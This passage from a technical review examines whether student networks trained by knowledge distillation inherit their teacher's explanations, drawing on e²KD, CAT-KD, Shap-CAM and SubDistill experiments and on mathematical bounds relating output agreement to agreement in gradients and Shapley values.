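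### Explanation-enhanced distillation

The widest set of tests concerns e²KD, short for explanation-enhanced knowledge distillation, which Parchami-Araghi and colleagues introduced. Its loss is

$$L=T^2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\sigma(z_t/T)\,\|\,\sigma(z_s/T)\big)+\beta\Big[1-\cos\big(E_t^{\hat c}(x),\,E_s^{\hat c}(x)\big)\Big]$$

ĉ is the class the teacher predicts, and both maps explain that class even if the student currently predicts another. The loss has no label term, so the soft-label weight is 1. For the four-cell maps used earlier, which have a cosine of 0.78, the bracketed term is 0.22 and adds 1.1 to the loss at β = 5. Unlike many feature-matching methods, this method doesn't pair up hidden layers, so it also works when the teacher and student have different architectures.

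The maps are Grad-CAM maps for ordinary networks. The team also used B-cos networks, which are designed so that a single set of weights on an image's pixels can summarise the whole computation for that image, and took those weights as the explanation.

Their first test measured how well a student learns from few images. They distilled teachers trained on all of ImageNet using 50 images per class (about 4% of the data), 200 images per class, or the full dataset. All figures are percentages, and "agreement" is how often the student's prediction matches the teacher's.

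| Teacher → student | Images per class | Accuracy: logit distillation | Accuracy: e²KD | Agreement: logit distillation | Agreement: e²KD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 → ResNet-18 | 50 | 49.8 | 54.9 | 55.5 | 61.7 |
| Same | 200 | 63.1 | 64.1 | 71.9 | 73.2 |
| Same | All | 71.8 | 71.8 | 81.2 | 81.6 |
| B-cos ResNet-34 → B-cos ResNet-18 | 50 | 35.3 | 43.9 | 38.4 | 48.4 |
| Same | All | 70.3 | 70.6 | 79.9 | 80.3 |
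| B-cos DenseNet-169 → B-cos ResNet-18 | 50 | 37.3 | 45.4 | 40.2 | 49.0 |
| Same | All | 71.2 | 71.9 | 78.8 | 79.8 |

The gains are large when images are scarce but nearly vanish as the training set grows. That makes sense if a map works as extra supervision. A Grad-CAM map for these networks has 7 by 7 cells, so each image gives the student 49 more numbers to learn from, and those numbers matter less once it has seen over a million images. With the full data, the ordinary student gains 0.4 points of agreement and no accuracy, which might be random variation between runs.

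The explanation term also helped when the distillation images came from a different dataset than the teacher's. The team distilled an ImageNet teacher using only SUN397, a collection of scene photographs, and tested the student on ImageNet. Adding the term raised accuracy from 14.9% to 19.8% and agreement with the teacher's predictions from 16.7% to 22.1%.

These ImageNet figures show that copying the teacher's maps helps a student copy its predictions, which would be surprising if the maps had nothing to do with how the teacher computes those predictions. None of the figures measures how closely the student's maps matched the teacher's after training.

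### Which part of the method produces the gain

Class attention transfer, or CAT-KD (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2023), is a closely related method. It matches the student's class activation maps, a forerunner of Grad-CAM, to the teacher's after shrinking both to 2 by 2 cells. With 50 images per class, it reached 32.2% accuracy in the ResNet-34 test, compared with 54.9% for e²KD. This gap may appear to come entirely from the kind of explanation used.

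Parchami-Araghi and colleagues turned CAT-KD into their own method one step at a time. The first step, using full 7 by 7 maps, lowered accuracy to 24.4%, because CAT-KD's loss averages over cells and the larger maps weakened the explanation term about twelvefold. Restoring the term's strength brought accuracy to 35.0%. Training on the teacher's probabilities instead of the labels, and explaining only the teacher's top class, raised it to 53.1%. Switching to Grad-CAM then left accuracy almost unchanged, at 52.9%.

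Most of the gap therefore came from adding the teacher's probabilities. Logit distillation alone reaches 49.8%, so a fair estimate is that explanations add about 5 points. The ranking of the methods also changes with the amount of data. For the B-cos ResNet-34 with 50 images per class, CAT-KD reached 53.1% and e²KD only 43.9%, but with the full data CAT-KD fell well behind.

### Frozen explanations

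Distillation normally runs the teacher at every training step, because each step crops and flips the images differently. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues tried computing the teacher's output and explanation map once per image, storing them, and applying the same crops and flips to the stored map as to the image. The altered map only approximates the one the teacher would produce for the altered image. If a crop removes a husky's head, the teacher might rely more on the tail, but the stored map would still show the tail as unimportant.

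The approximation worked well with little data. With the DenseNet-169 teacher and 50 images per class, the student reached 33.4% accuracy when trained on frozen outputs alone and 38.7% when frozen maps were added. This was slightly above the 37.3% from ordinary distillation with a live teacher. With all of ImageNet, adding frozen maps still raised accuracy, from 68.7% to 69.5%, but a live teacher without maps gave 71.2%.

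### Birds on the wrong background

Waterbirds-100 is a harder test of whether matching changes what a student relies on. The task is to tell land birds from water birds. In the training images, every water bird appears over water and every land bird over land, so a network can classify them perfectly from the background alone. The teachers had earlier been trained with human annotations to focus on the bird. The team distilled the teachers into students using the biased images, then tested the students on images with the backgrounds reversed.

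| Student of a ResNet-50 | Accuracy: logit distillation | Accuracy: e²KD | Agreement: logit distillation | Agreement: e²KD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 20.5 | 32.2 | 55.5 | 64.4 |
| EfficientNet | 27.5 | 37.8 | 59.0 | 68.7 |
| MobileNet | 22.3 | 36.0 | 57.0 | 68.2 |
| ShuffleNet | 23.1 | 37.0 | 57.1 | 68.6 |

These gains of 10 to 14 points in accuracy are the best evidence that explanation matching can alter a student's behaviour, because the students' training images did not have reversed backgrounds. Accuracy on ordinary test images did not reveal the reliance on backgrounds. Example heatmaps for a conventionally distilled student highlight the background even though the student classifies the bird correctly.

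An e²KD student with 37% accuracy still performs below the 50% expected by chance. With two classes and reversed backgrounds, every error is a prediction that matches the background, so the student's predictions match the background in 63% of the images. The teacher also makes these errors, with an accuracy of 61.2%. Explanation matching closed only about a third of the accuracy gap between the logit-distilled student and the teacher.

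Part of the gain might also come from tuning. In the main experiment, with a ResNet-18 student, the team tried two settings for logit distillation and eight for e²KD, and chose the best on validation images that included reversed backgrounds. This gave e²KD more chances to find a good setting, but the extra tuning probably can't explain gains of this size across four other architectures.

Even without an explanation term, mixup, which blends pairs of training images, and a training schedule five times as long both also raised the ResNet-18 student's agreement with its teacher under reversed backgrounds. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues take this as further support for an existing hypothesis that logit distillation could be enough if it ran for long enough. Combining e²KD with mixup and the longer schedule worked better still.

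### Two teachers with different habits

The PASCAL VOC experiment used two B-cos ResNet-50 teachers that earlier researchers had trained to produce different explanations. One was trained to keep its attribution inside the box that people had drawn around the object. This is measured by the share of attribution inside the box, the same idea as relevance mass accuracy. The other was trained to fill the box, which is measured by the overlap between the highlighted region and the box. If matching the teacher's explanations merely improved students in general, both teachers would produce similar students.

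| Network | Teacher trained to stay inside: share inside (%) | Overlap (%) | Teacher trained to fill the box: share inside (%) | Overlap (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 75.7 | 21.3 | 65.0 | 49.7 |
| Undistilled student | 50.0 | 29.0 | 50.0 | 29.0 |
| Logit distillation | 60.1 | 31.6 | 58.9 | 35.7 |
| e²KD | 71.1 | 24.8 | 60.3 | 45.7 |

The two teachers differ by 10.7 points in the share inside the box and by 28.4 in overlap. Their e²KD students differ by 10.8 and 20.9 points, and their logit-distilled students by only 1.2 and 4.1. Matching explanations therefore preserved most of the difference between the teachers, which logit distillation mostly removed.

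The first teacher had little overlap, so its student had less than an undistilled student (24.8 against 29.0). This is a success in agreement with the teacher, even though localisation got worse by that measure. The F1 score for predictions, which combines precision and recall, also improved, from 60.1 to 67.6 for the first teacher's student and from 62.7 to 64.8 for the second's.

The student trained with logit distillation also beat the undistilled student on both localisation measures, contrary to what Wilfling and colleagues found. The teachers' explanations were unusually well placed here, so the students may have had more to gain from them.

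### From a convolutional network to a vision transformer

Differences in design can also affect explanations. In a vision transformer with patches of 16 by 16 pixels, moving the picture by 8 pixels changes the contents of every patch, and the explanation can change sharply. A shift of 16 pixels lines the picture up with the patch grid again. Convolutional networks slide overlapping filters across the image and are less sensitive to small shifts.

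Parchami-Araghi and colleagues distilled a B-cos DenseNet-169 into a small B-cos vision transformer and compared the student's explanations before and after shifting the image. With ordinary distillation, the similarity between the two explanations rose and fell in a 16-pixel cycle, as expected from the transformer's patches. With e²KD, which also trains the student to match the teacher's explanations, the similarity followed the teacher's 4-pixel cycle, so the student had learned explanations that its own architecture doesn't naturally produce. Compared with ordinary distillation, e²KD also raised the student's accuracy from 64.8% to 66.3% and its agreement with the teacher's predictions from 70.1% to 71.8%.

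A frozen map moves exactly with the image, so it is perfectly stable under shifts, unlike the maps the teacher computes live. When a transformer was trained on frozen maps, its explanations became almost perfectly stable too, a property they took from the training target and not from the teacher.

### Shapley values in the loss

In *Shap-CAM*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2022) compute a Shapley value for each cell of a network's last feature maps. They remove a cell by replacing its values with the average over the whole map, and estimate its contribution by adding cells back in random orders. To test distillation, they trained a student with a penalty on the squared difference between its explanation maps and the teacher's, and compared several kinds of map. The teacher had 2.2 million parameters and the student 0.7 million. The table gives percentage error rates on CIFAR-10.

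| Map in the added term | Without the teacher's probabilities | With the teacher's probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.78 | 5.68 |
| Grad-CAM | 6.86 | 5.80 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 6.74 | 5.56 |
| Score-CAM | 6.75 | 5.42 |
| Shap-CAM | 6.69 | 5.37 |

Shap-CAM has the lowest error in both columns, but the margins are small. On the test set of 10,000 images, the drop from 6.78% to 6.69% is nine images, and the drop from 5.68% to 5.37% is 31 images. Sampling error alone is about 0.2 points at these error rates, and Zheng and colleagues report no repeated runs. Matching Grad-CAM maps slightly increased the error, whereas in Park's experiments it improved predictions. The experiment also doesn't measure whether the student's Shapley values moved towards the teacher's, so it doesn't show whether direct matching preserves them.

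### Matching relevant subspaces

SubDistill, the January 2026 method by Chormai and colleagues for students that need only some of the teacher's classes, has no pixel map in its loss. For each chosen hidden layer, the added term is

$$D_l=\mathbb{E}\,\Big\lVert V(a_s-\mu_s)-U^{\top}(a_t-\mu_t)\Big\rVert^2$$

The vectors a_t and a_s are the teacher's and student's activations, and μ_t and μ_s are their averages. U selects a limited number of directions in the teacher's layer along which the activations vary strongly and to which the teacher's margin between its top two classes is sensitive. If the student only has to tell wading birds apart, U excludes a direction that matters only for trucks.

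V aligns the student's activations with the selected directions using only rotations and reflections. A more flexible mapping could compensate for differences between the layers, making the loss low even though the student's layer remained unlike the teacher's.

The team explained the students with LRP, integrated gradients and sampled Shapley values, then correlated their scores for small image patches with the teacher's. The SubDistill student's scores correlated more strongly with the teacher's than those of students trained on outputs alone or with VKD, a recent layer-matching method. This was true for all three attribution methods, none of which had served as a training target. With LRP, the advantage grew when the team cut the training data from 80% to 25% of the available images.

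This is the most direct evidence that training can bring a student's Shapley values closer to its teacher's. The estimates are rough because the team averaged over only 25 random patch orderings and used a tenth of the test images, but that noise affects all the students.

SubDistill may work for reasons other than its use of explanation methods. Choosing U only by the amount of variation in the activations lowered accuracy on wading birds slightly, from 96.8% to 96.5%, and raised accuracy on domestic cats from 73.1% to 75.1%. Leaving out the student's average μ_s reduced accuracy much more. These comparisons measure only accuracy, so how much each part contributes to explanation agreement remains unknown.

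### Matching the map without the computation

A measure is weak evidence of success if the student was trained to optimise it. If a student is trained to increase the cosine similarity between its Grad-CAM maps and the teacher's, a high similarity on new images mainly confirms that the training generalised. The similarity would be just as high if the student had learned to produce matching maps in a way unconnected with its predictions.

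Zheng and colleagues cite Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), who fine-tuned networks so that gradient-based explanations changed radically while accuracy stayed nearly the same. They aimed to deceive, but training a student on its teacher's explanations uses the same method of adjusting a network's weights to produce a chosen map.

A student can match the teacher's Grad-CAM map and still rely on different parts of the image, because a cell in the last layer of a deep convolutional network can draw on a large area of it. If the teacher's map highlights a dog's face, for example, the student could detect snow at the edges of the photograph and encode it in the cells over the face. Its map would match the teacher's, but its prediction would still depend on the snow. Shap-CAM has the same weakness because it removes cells of the last layer rather than parts of the photograph.

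Defenders of explanation matching can point out that Park's student improved on LRP, excitation backprop and RAP, attribution methods that were not used in training and that trace relevance by different rules from Grad-CAM. Park and colleagues expected this, reasoning that any method that finds the decisive regions should find similar ones. The argument has some force, but the methods were applied to the same network and could all miss the same things.

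The Waterbirds result is a stronger reply because it doesn't depend on a heatmap. A student that moved its map onto the bird but still computed its answer from the water would gain nothing when the backgrounds were reversed. The students gained 10 to 14 points, so some of the computation must have changed. They still followed the background in most images, so a better map doesn't guarantee that a shortcut is gone. B-cos explanations should be harder to fake than Grad-CAM maps because the weights in the explanation are the ones that produce the output for that image.

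### Teachers that rely on shortcuts

Explanation matching trains the student to copy the teacher's explanations even when the teacher relies on the wrong features. If the teacher recognises huskies by the snow, the added term penalises a student for relying on the dog instead. An undistilled student might have learned to use the dog, and a student distilled without the added term would not have been penalised for doing so. A mild version of this effect appeared in the VOC experiment, where one student's overlap with the object fell below the undistilled student's because its teacher's overlap was low.

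For someone who has audited the teacher, it is still desirable that the student shares the teacher's faults, because the audit could have found them. It is therefore sensible to repair the teacher first and then distil it with explanation matching, as Parchami-Araghi and colleagues did with teachers that already relied on the bird in the image.

The danger is greater when nobody has checked the teacher. Park and colleagues warn that their method can create "a false sense of security", for example when a health monitor wrongly classifies someone as healthy and gives a convincing explanation. The Waterbirds experiments used only teachers trained to rely on the bird. Repeating them with a teacher that relies on the water would measure the harm directly. If matching copies the shortcut, the e²KD student should do worse than the logit-distilled one when the backgrounds are reversed.

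## Whether matching outputs forces matching explanations

The three views first part over a mathematical question. Suppose distillation succeeds, so that the student's output f_s is always within some small number ε of the teacher's output f_t:

$$|f_t(x)-f_s(x)|\le\varepsilon$$

Matching a teacher's outputs does not limit how far a student's gradients can differ from the teacher's. It does limit the difference between their Shapley values, but only if the outputs also match on the artificial inputs that a Shapley method creates when it removes features.

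### Gradients

A gradient measures slope, and two curves can stay close together while their slopes differ enormously. Take a model with one input, and let the student's output be the teacher's plus a fine ripple:

$$f_s(x)=f_t(x)+0.01\sin(10000x)$$

Suppose a student's output equals its teacher's plus a small ripple, 0.01 sin(10000x). The outputs never differ by more than 0.01, but the ripple's slope is 100 cos(10000x), so the two slopes differ by up to 100. Where the teacher's slope is 1, the student's can be anywhere from −99 to 101. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) generalize this in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*. Adding ε sin(mx) to a model's loss changes the loss by at most ε and the slope by up to εm for each input, and m can be arbitrarily large.

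Testing on more images might not reveal the ripple. If x is the brightness of a pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, an ordinary image file stores 256 levels about 0.004 apart, and six full ripples fit between two neighbouring levels.

Integrated gradients solve the problem for a single input feature, because the ripple's ups and downs cancel along the path, but not for two features. Suppose the student's output equals the teacher's plus a ripple of 0.01 sin(10000(x₁ − x₂)), and integrated gradients are computed at (1, 1) from a baseline of (0, 0). Along the straight path between these points, x₁ = x₂, so the ripple stays at zero, but its slope is 100 in x₁ and −100 in x₂. The student's integrated gradients therefore differ from the teacher's by 100 for x₁ and −100 for x₂. These differences cancel in the total, so completeness still holds.

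Training is not expected to produce an exact sine wave. The example proves only that close outputs do not guarantee matching gradients, and that any argument for matching gradients needs a further assumption about how smooth the networks are.

### The same function added to every logit

Gradients can differ even when the student's probabilities match the teacher's exactly. If g(x) is any function of the input, adding it to every logit leaves the softmax unchanged:

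$$\frac{e^{z_i+g(x)}}{\sum_j e^{z_j+g(x)}}=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Adding the same function g(x) to every logit of the student leaves its softmax probabilities unchanged at any temperature T, because the factor e^{g(x)/T} cancels from the numerator and denominator. Both terms of the distillation loss depend on the logits only through these probabilities, so the loss doesn't change either. But the gradient of every logit with respect to the input shifts by the gradient of g.

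Let x₁ measure how clearly a dog's face is visible and x₂ how much snow there is. The teacher's logits are 2x₁ for "husky" and 0 for "wolf", and the student's are 2x₁ + 5x₂ and 5x₂. Both networks give "husky" the same probability for every image, and that probability doesn't depend on snow. But the gradient of the husky logit is (2, 0) for the teacher and (2, 5) for the student, so a saliency map computed from that logit would make the student appear to rely mostly on snow. Shapley values computed from the logit would also differ between the two networks, by the Shapley values of the shared term 5x₂.

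Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that individual logits and their gradients are "meaningless on their own", and advise against using logit gradients to interpret networks. They list the original saliency map and Grad-CAM among the methods that do this. Many image classifiers average each feature map and pass the averages to a final linear layer. Adding the same number to all of one map's weights in that layer changes the map's Grad-CAM weight for every class without changing any probability. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) also notes that two training runs could produce networks with the same outputs and very different pre-softmax gradients.

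Ordinary training probably makes only limited use of this freedom. The gradients of the loss with respect to the logits sum to zero across classes, because the student's probabilities and the targets both sum to one. Plain gradient descent therefore leaves the sum of the final layer's weights over the classes at its random starting value, unless weight decay (a penalty on large weights) shrinks it. Other optimisers, such as Adam, don't preserve the sum exactly.

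A careful comparison can remove the problem by explaining the log-probability of a class instead of its logit:

$$\nabla\log p_i=\nabla z_i-\sum_j p_j\nabla z_j$$

Adding g to every logit adds the gradient of g to both terms on the right, so it cancels. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) uses log-probabilities in this way, although its purpose is to connect attributions with theory about training. Srinivas and Fleuret warn that the gradient of a log-probability is close to zero for very confident predictions, so random noise from training can dominate it. Taking the difference between two logits also cancels g, and the gradient of that difference doesn't shrink as confidence grows. In the husky example, it is (2, 0) for both networks.

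### A bound for Shapley values

Shapley values average differences in output, not slopes, so a fine ripple has little effect on them. They are also linear in the model. Each v(S) is an average of the model's outputs, so if h = f_t − f_s is the difference between teacher and student, then

$$\phi_i(f_t)-\phi_i(f_s)=\phi_i(h)$$

Suppose h is between −ε and ε on every input the method uses, including those with features filled in. Its averages v_h(S) are then in the same range, and adding a feature can move them by at most 2ε, from one end to the other. A Shapley value is an average of such moves, so

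$$|\phi_i(f_t)-\phi_i(f_s)|\le 2\varepsilon$$

If the outputs agree to within 0.01, no feature's Shapley value can differ by more than 0.02.

Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, prove a general result for methods that remove features. For Shapley values, it implies that the distance between the two models' lists of d attributions is at most 2ε√d. They describe their bounds as worst cases that are often far too cautious. For instance, the two attributions for one feature can differ by the full 2ε only if the attributions for every other feature are identical.

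The bound is most useful with few features. If an image has 196 patches and their Shapley values sum to 0.9, their average is less than 0.005. A difference of 0.02 in one patch's value would be more than four times that average, even though the outputs agree to within 0.01.

The condition on filled-in inputs matters more than the size of the bound. The conditional rule fills in only values that are consistent with the data, so agreement on realistic inputs is enough. The interventional rule also requires agreement on unrealistic combinations, and so does the usual practice with images of replacing missing patches with a fixed colour. Lin and colleagues also cover partial agreement. If a share q of the filled-in inputs falls where the networks agree to within ε, then for probabilities

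$$|v_t(S)-v_s(S)|\le q\,\varepsilon+(1-q)$$

With q = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the gap can be as large as 0.109, and a Shapley value can differ by up to twice that. With q = 0, the bound allows any difference.

Distillation also minimises an average loss, which doesn't guarantee a small gap on every input. This matters less under the conditional rule, because averaging h over missing features can't increase its average size. The two networks' Shapley values for a feature therefore differ, on average over the data, by at most twice the average gap in output. This bound holds only for exact Shapley values, and Lin and colleagues note that estimating the conditional rule is complex and prone to error. Their image experiments used fixed replacement values instead.

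### Two features that are always equal

The earlier example of two equal features shows that whether Shapley values match can depend on the removal rule. In the data, (0, 0) and (1, 1) are equally common. The teacher returns x₁ and the student returns x₂, so ε is zero on the data. The table gives the average outputs v(S) used to compute both models' Shapley values for (1, 1).

| Known features | Teacher, interventional | Student, interventional | Either network, conditional |
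|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₁ only | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| x₂ only | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Under the interventional rule, fixing x₁ raises the teacher's average output by 0.5 whether x₁ comes first or second, and fixing x₂ never changes that average. The teacher's Shapley values are therefore (0.5, 0), and the student's are (0, 0.5). Under the conditional rule, the first feature determines the second, so the first adds 0.5 and the second adds nothing. Each feature comes first in half the orders, so both networks' Shapley values are (0.25, 0.25).

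The interventional result is consistent with the bound. The interventional method fills in the missing feature without regard to the known one, which produces the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1). The teacher and student differ by 1 on those inputs, so the bound allows their Shapley values to differ by up to 2.

Whether the two networks "use the same reasoning" depends on what the phrase means. The interventional rule measures which inputs the network's calculation responds to, and it gives opposite answers for the two networks. The conditional rule, which measures which inputs help predict the network's output given how the data are distributed, gives the same answer for both. Janzing and colleagues defend the interventional rule on causal grounds, treating the numbers fed into a program as causes of its output, separate from the real properties they describe. A person's age and income may be related,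 but a programmer can change one in the input without changing the other.

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) calls the choice a catch-22 because the interventional rule uses unfamiliar inputs, and avoiding them requires modeling how the features are related. It also cites researchers who think indirect influence deserves credit. Lin and colleagues consider it "perhaps reasonable" that networks that make the same predictions on all realistic inputs should receive the same attributions.

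The conditional rule has a serious drawback for someone who audits a teacher and deploys its student. If the outputs match on the data, exact conditional values must match too, so their agreement gives no further evidence about how the student works. For example, if snow appeared in every husky photograph and in no others, a student that used only the snow could get the same conditional values as a teacher that used only the dog.

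The conditional rule separates the two networks better once the features sometimes differ. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) analyses a version in which x₂ equals x₁ only with probability p. At p = 0.9, the conditional values for (1, 1) are (0.3, 0.2) for the teacher and (0.2, 0.3) for the student. These explanations are still similar, even though the networks disagree on 10% of inputs. The interventional values remain (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5). The paper regards the credit that conditional values give to the unused feature as misleading.

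Lin and colleagues ran a similar test with two logistic regression models, whose weights were (5, 0, 3, 1) and (0, 5, 3, 1). The first two inputs were identical in the data. The models' Shapley values were almost the same under the conditional rule, but could differ greatly under the interventional rule or with fixed replacement values. The conditional rule's advantage shrank as the researchers weakened the correlation between the first two inputs. They wrote both models by hand, so the test confirms the mathematics but doesn't establish how often distillation produces such a pair.

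### How closely real students match their teachers

Researchers have deliberately built networks whose outputs stay the same while their explanations change. Ordinary distillation usually doesn't even make the student's outputs match the teacher's.

In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) measured how often students predict the same class as their teachers. They trained the students only on the teachers' probabilities, so the true labels could not cause them to disagree. In an easy case, a small network for handwritten digits agreed with a teacher of the same design more than 99% of the time, given enough images. A ResNet-56 student trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, also had the same design as its teacher, so a perfect copy was possible. But the two agreed on fewer than 80% of test images, even when the team doubled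 the training set with artificial images.

This result counts against the idea that students differ from their teachers mainly because they are small. In further experiments, enlarging the student barely improved agreement when the teacher was an ensemble, a group of networks whose predictions are averaged. Agreement was also low with VGG networks, on ImageNet and on film reviews.

Stanton and colleagues traced much of the problem to optimisation, the process of adjusting weights to reduce the loss. A ResNet-20 student agreed with a teacher of the same architecture on only 79% of the student's training images after 300 passes through the data, and on 83% after 5,000. They then started students from a blend of random weights and the teacher's final weights. Training got stuck at a poor solution when the teacher's weights made up a quarter or less of the blend, but the student reached nearly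 100% agreement when they made up 37.5%. Starting from the teacher's *initial* weights did not improve test agreement, which was 77.1%, compared with 77.2% from unrelated random weights.

They also checked how much of the agreement was due to copying, since two accurate networks agree on many images simply because both are right. For comparison, they distilled a second student from an unrelated teacher. Such students often agreed with the first teacher nearly as well as its own student did. ImageNet results from Parchami-Araghi and colleagues are consistent with this. An undistilled ResNet-18 agreed with a ResNet-34 on 76.8% of images, and logit distillation raised agreement by only 4.4 percentage points. Students trained with attention transfer and contrastive distillation agreed slightly less often than the undistilled network, at 74.9% and 74.6%.

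When the student and teacher predict different classes, the Shapley bound can be too loose to be useful. Suppose the teacher gives "husky" a probability of 0.8 and "wolf" 0.1, while the student gives "wolf" a higher probability than "husky". At least one of the student's two probabilities must then differ from the teacher's by 0.35 or more, so the bound allows Shapley values to differ by 0.7. Disagreement matters less when both networks give two classes nearly equal probabilities, since a tiny change in output can then reverse the prediction. Prediction agreement doesn't distinguish these cases, which is a reason to report the gap in probabilities as well.

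Stanton and colleagues found that the students closest to their teachers were not always the most accurate. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues, 2025) also studied students with the same design as their teachers, and again agreement never reached 100%. Across training sets of different sizes, however, the students that gained most in agreement also gained most in accuracy. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that distillation brought student language models closer to their teachers than ordinary fine-tuning did, but closeness was only weakly related to performance.

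Lanzillotta's team also compared which pairs of images each network represented as similar just before its output layer. For image classifiers, logit distillation brought this pattern closer to the teacher's, even though the loss contained no term for it. Distilled students also resembled each other more than they resembled networks trained on labels. Comparing the networks neuron by neuron gave no clear result. In language models, the distilled student was often less like the teacher than a student trained without a teacher. The image results give some support to the view that image classifiers pass on more than the loss requires. But similar representations don't guarantee similar attributions, which also depend on how the network computes the representation from the pixels.

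### What smoothness would add

With a limit on curvature, close outputs do imply close gradients. Let M be the fastest rate at which the slope of the difference h can change. Suppose the outputs agree to within ε up to a distance r on either side of x. Over that stretch, the average slope of h is at most ε/r, and the slope at x itself can differ from the average by at most Mr/2. The best choice of r gives

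$$|h'(x)|\le\sqrt{2\varepsilon M}$$

With ε = 0.01 and M = 2, the slopes at x differ by at most 0.2, and the outputs need to agree only at inputs within 0.1 of x. For the ripple, M is a million, so the limit rises to 141, which allows the actual slope difference of 100.

The usual image classifiers don't meet this smoothness condition exactly, because the slope of a ReLU jumps at zero. A deeper limitation is that the gradients are only guaranteed to match if the outputs also agree when each pixel changes on its own. Smoothness rules out ripples in the output, but it doesn't stop a student from relying on a different one of two redundant features. For example, if x₁ and x₂ are equal in every input in the data, a teacher that outputs x₁ and a student that outputs x₂ agree on all of the data. Both functions are smooth, but their gradients are (1, 0) and (0, 1).

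Lin and colleagues trained networks with increasing weight decay, which tends to limit how steep a network can be. They found that with more weight decay, a network's Shapley values changed less when they added small random changes to the input. This experiment measured how stable each network's explanations were across inputs and did not test whether two networks' explanations agree.

Srinivas and Fleuret compared gradient maps from two ResNet-18 networks, one trained normally and the other with a penalty on large gradients, which lowered its accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 78.0% to 76.6%. They removed the pixels that each network's map ranked lowest and measured the normal network's accuracy. The normal network stayed more accurate when the pixels were chosen using the penalised network's maps than when they were chosen using its own. Evidently, a plain gradient map can be so noisy that another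 network's map describes the first network better. Using smoother networks should therefore reduce the part of the disagreement between teacher and student maps that is only noise.

### What augmentation and masked inputs would add

Redundant features require inputs that separate them. One way to create such inputs is to add independent random noise to each feature during distillation. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the difference h is linear, the average squared gap in output becomes

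$$\mathbb{E}\big[h(x+\text{noise})^2\big]=h(x)^2+\sigma^2\lVert\nabla h(x)\rVert^2$$

The last term penalises differences in gradient, much as Jacobian matching does, but without computing gradients. In the two-feature example, h is x₁ − x₂, which is zero on the data. Noise with σ = 0.1 raises the average squared gap to 0.02, and the student would have to switch to the teacher's feature to remove the gap. The formula is only approximate for a curved function.

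In Stanton and colleagues' experiments, extra inputs improved agreement between student and teacher only slightly at best. With a teacher made of five ResNet-56 networks and T = 4, agreement on test images was 84.5% with ordinary cropping and flipping and 86% with mixup, the best policy. Training on noise or on images from unrelated sources lowered both agreement and accuracy. Extra inputs also made the teacher harder to copy. When the team combined rotations, vertical flips and colour changes, a student with the same design as its teacher agreed with it on only about 60% of the altered training images. The team didn't measure attributions, so augmentation could still have moved the students' gradients closer to the teacher's.

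For Shapley values, the more direct approach is to distil on the masked inputs that the explanation method will use. If the method replaces missing patches with grey, the student would train to match the teacher on images with random patches greyed out. If the masks follow the weights in the Shapley formula, the bound limits the average difference in Shapley values to twice the average gap in output on the masked images. In the two-feature example with zero as the replacement value, masking turns (1, 1) into (1, 0) and (0, 1), where the teacher and student give opposite answers, so the loss would correct the student.

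Lin and colleagues name accurate distillation as a case where attributions should stay similar, but they don't test a distilled student. Wilfling trained student networks on partly blacked-out images but didn't compare their maps with the teacher's. A suitable experiment would distil two otherwise identical students, one with masking and one without, and compare their interventional Shapley values with the teacher's. It should also test a replacement colour that neither student has seen, since a student could match the teacher on grey patches but differ on blurred ones.

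Masking also has a drawback. A teacher trained only on complete photographs may produce arbitrary outputs for one that is half covered in grey, and a small student would have to use some of its capacity to reproduce them. Training the teacher on masked images first would give the student more sensible outputs to copy.

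## How loss weight, architecture and data change the result

The mathematics doesn't settle whether a student's explanations will match its teacher's, so the answer may depend on how researchers train the student. Studies that reached opposite conclusions used different soft-label weights, temperatures, architectures and amounts of data. Czufarow and Babin varied the soft-label weight, temperature and architecture in a September 2026 preprint.

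### Soft-label weight and temperature

Their main experiment used ImageNet to distill ResNet-152 into ResNet-34, which has about a third as many parameters. They scored the students' heatmaps against the object masks in PASCAL VOC 2012, using relevance mass accuracy and relevance rank accuracy. In the table, "coarse" means Grad-CAM and "pixel" means Guided Grad-CAM. All figures are percentages.

| Student | Accuracy | Coarse mass | Coarse rank | Pixel mass | Pixel rank |
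|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undistilled | 73.3 | 9.15 | 10.02 | 20.27 | 20.41 |
| Alpha 0.1, T = 4 | 74.0 | 9.52 | 10.05 | 18.64 | 21.34 |
| Alpha 0.5, T = 1 | 74.0 | 9.69 | 9.93 | 18.53 | 21.49 |
| Alpha 0.5, T = 4 | 73.3 | 8.22 | 9.33 | 18.08 | 17.17 |
| Alpha 0.5, T = 10 | 73.4 | 8.39 | 9.55 | 18.54 | 18.13 |
| Alpha 0.9, T = 4 | 71.6 | 7.67 | 7.33 | 16.12 | 15.86 |

At alpha = 0.1, coarse mass rose by 0.37 percentage points (a relative gain of 4.0%) and accuracy improved slightly. At alpha = 0.9, accuracy and all four localisation scores fell. Coarse rank lost 2.7 points (a relative loss of 26.8%), and the largest absolute drop was in pixel rank, which lost 4.6 points. The scores are low to begin with, so small absolute changes produce larger relative ones.

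In Czufarow and Babin's experiments, pixel rank falls by 4.3 percentage points when the temperature T rises from 1 to 4, about as much as when alpha rises from 0.1 to 0.5 at T = 4. From T = 1 to T = 10, it falls by 3.4 points. Czufarow and Babin nevertheless conclude that the soft-label weight matters far more than the temperature, and write that a tenfold increase in T changes every score by less than two points. That is true from T = 4 to T = 10, where no score moves by more than one point, but this is only a 2.5-fold increase.

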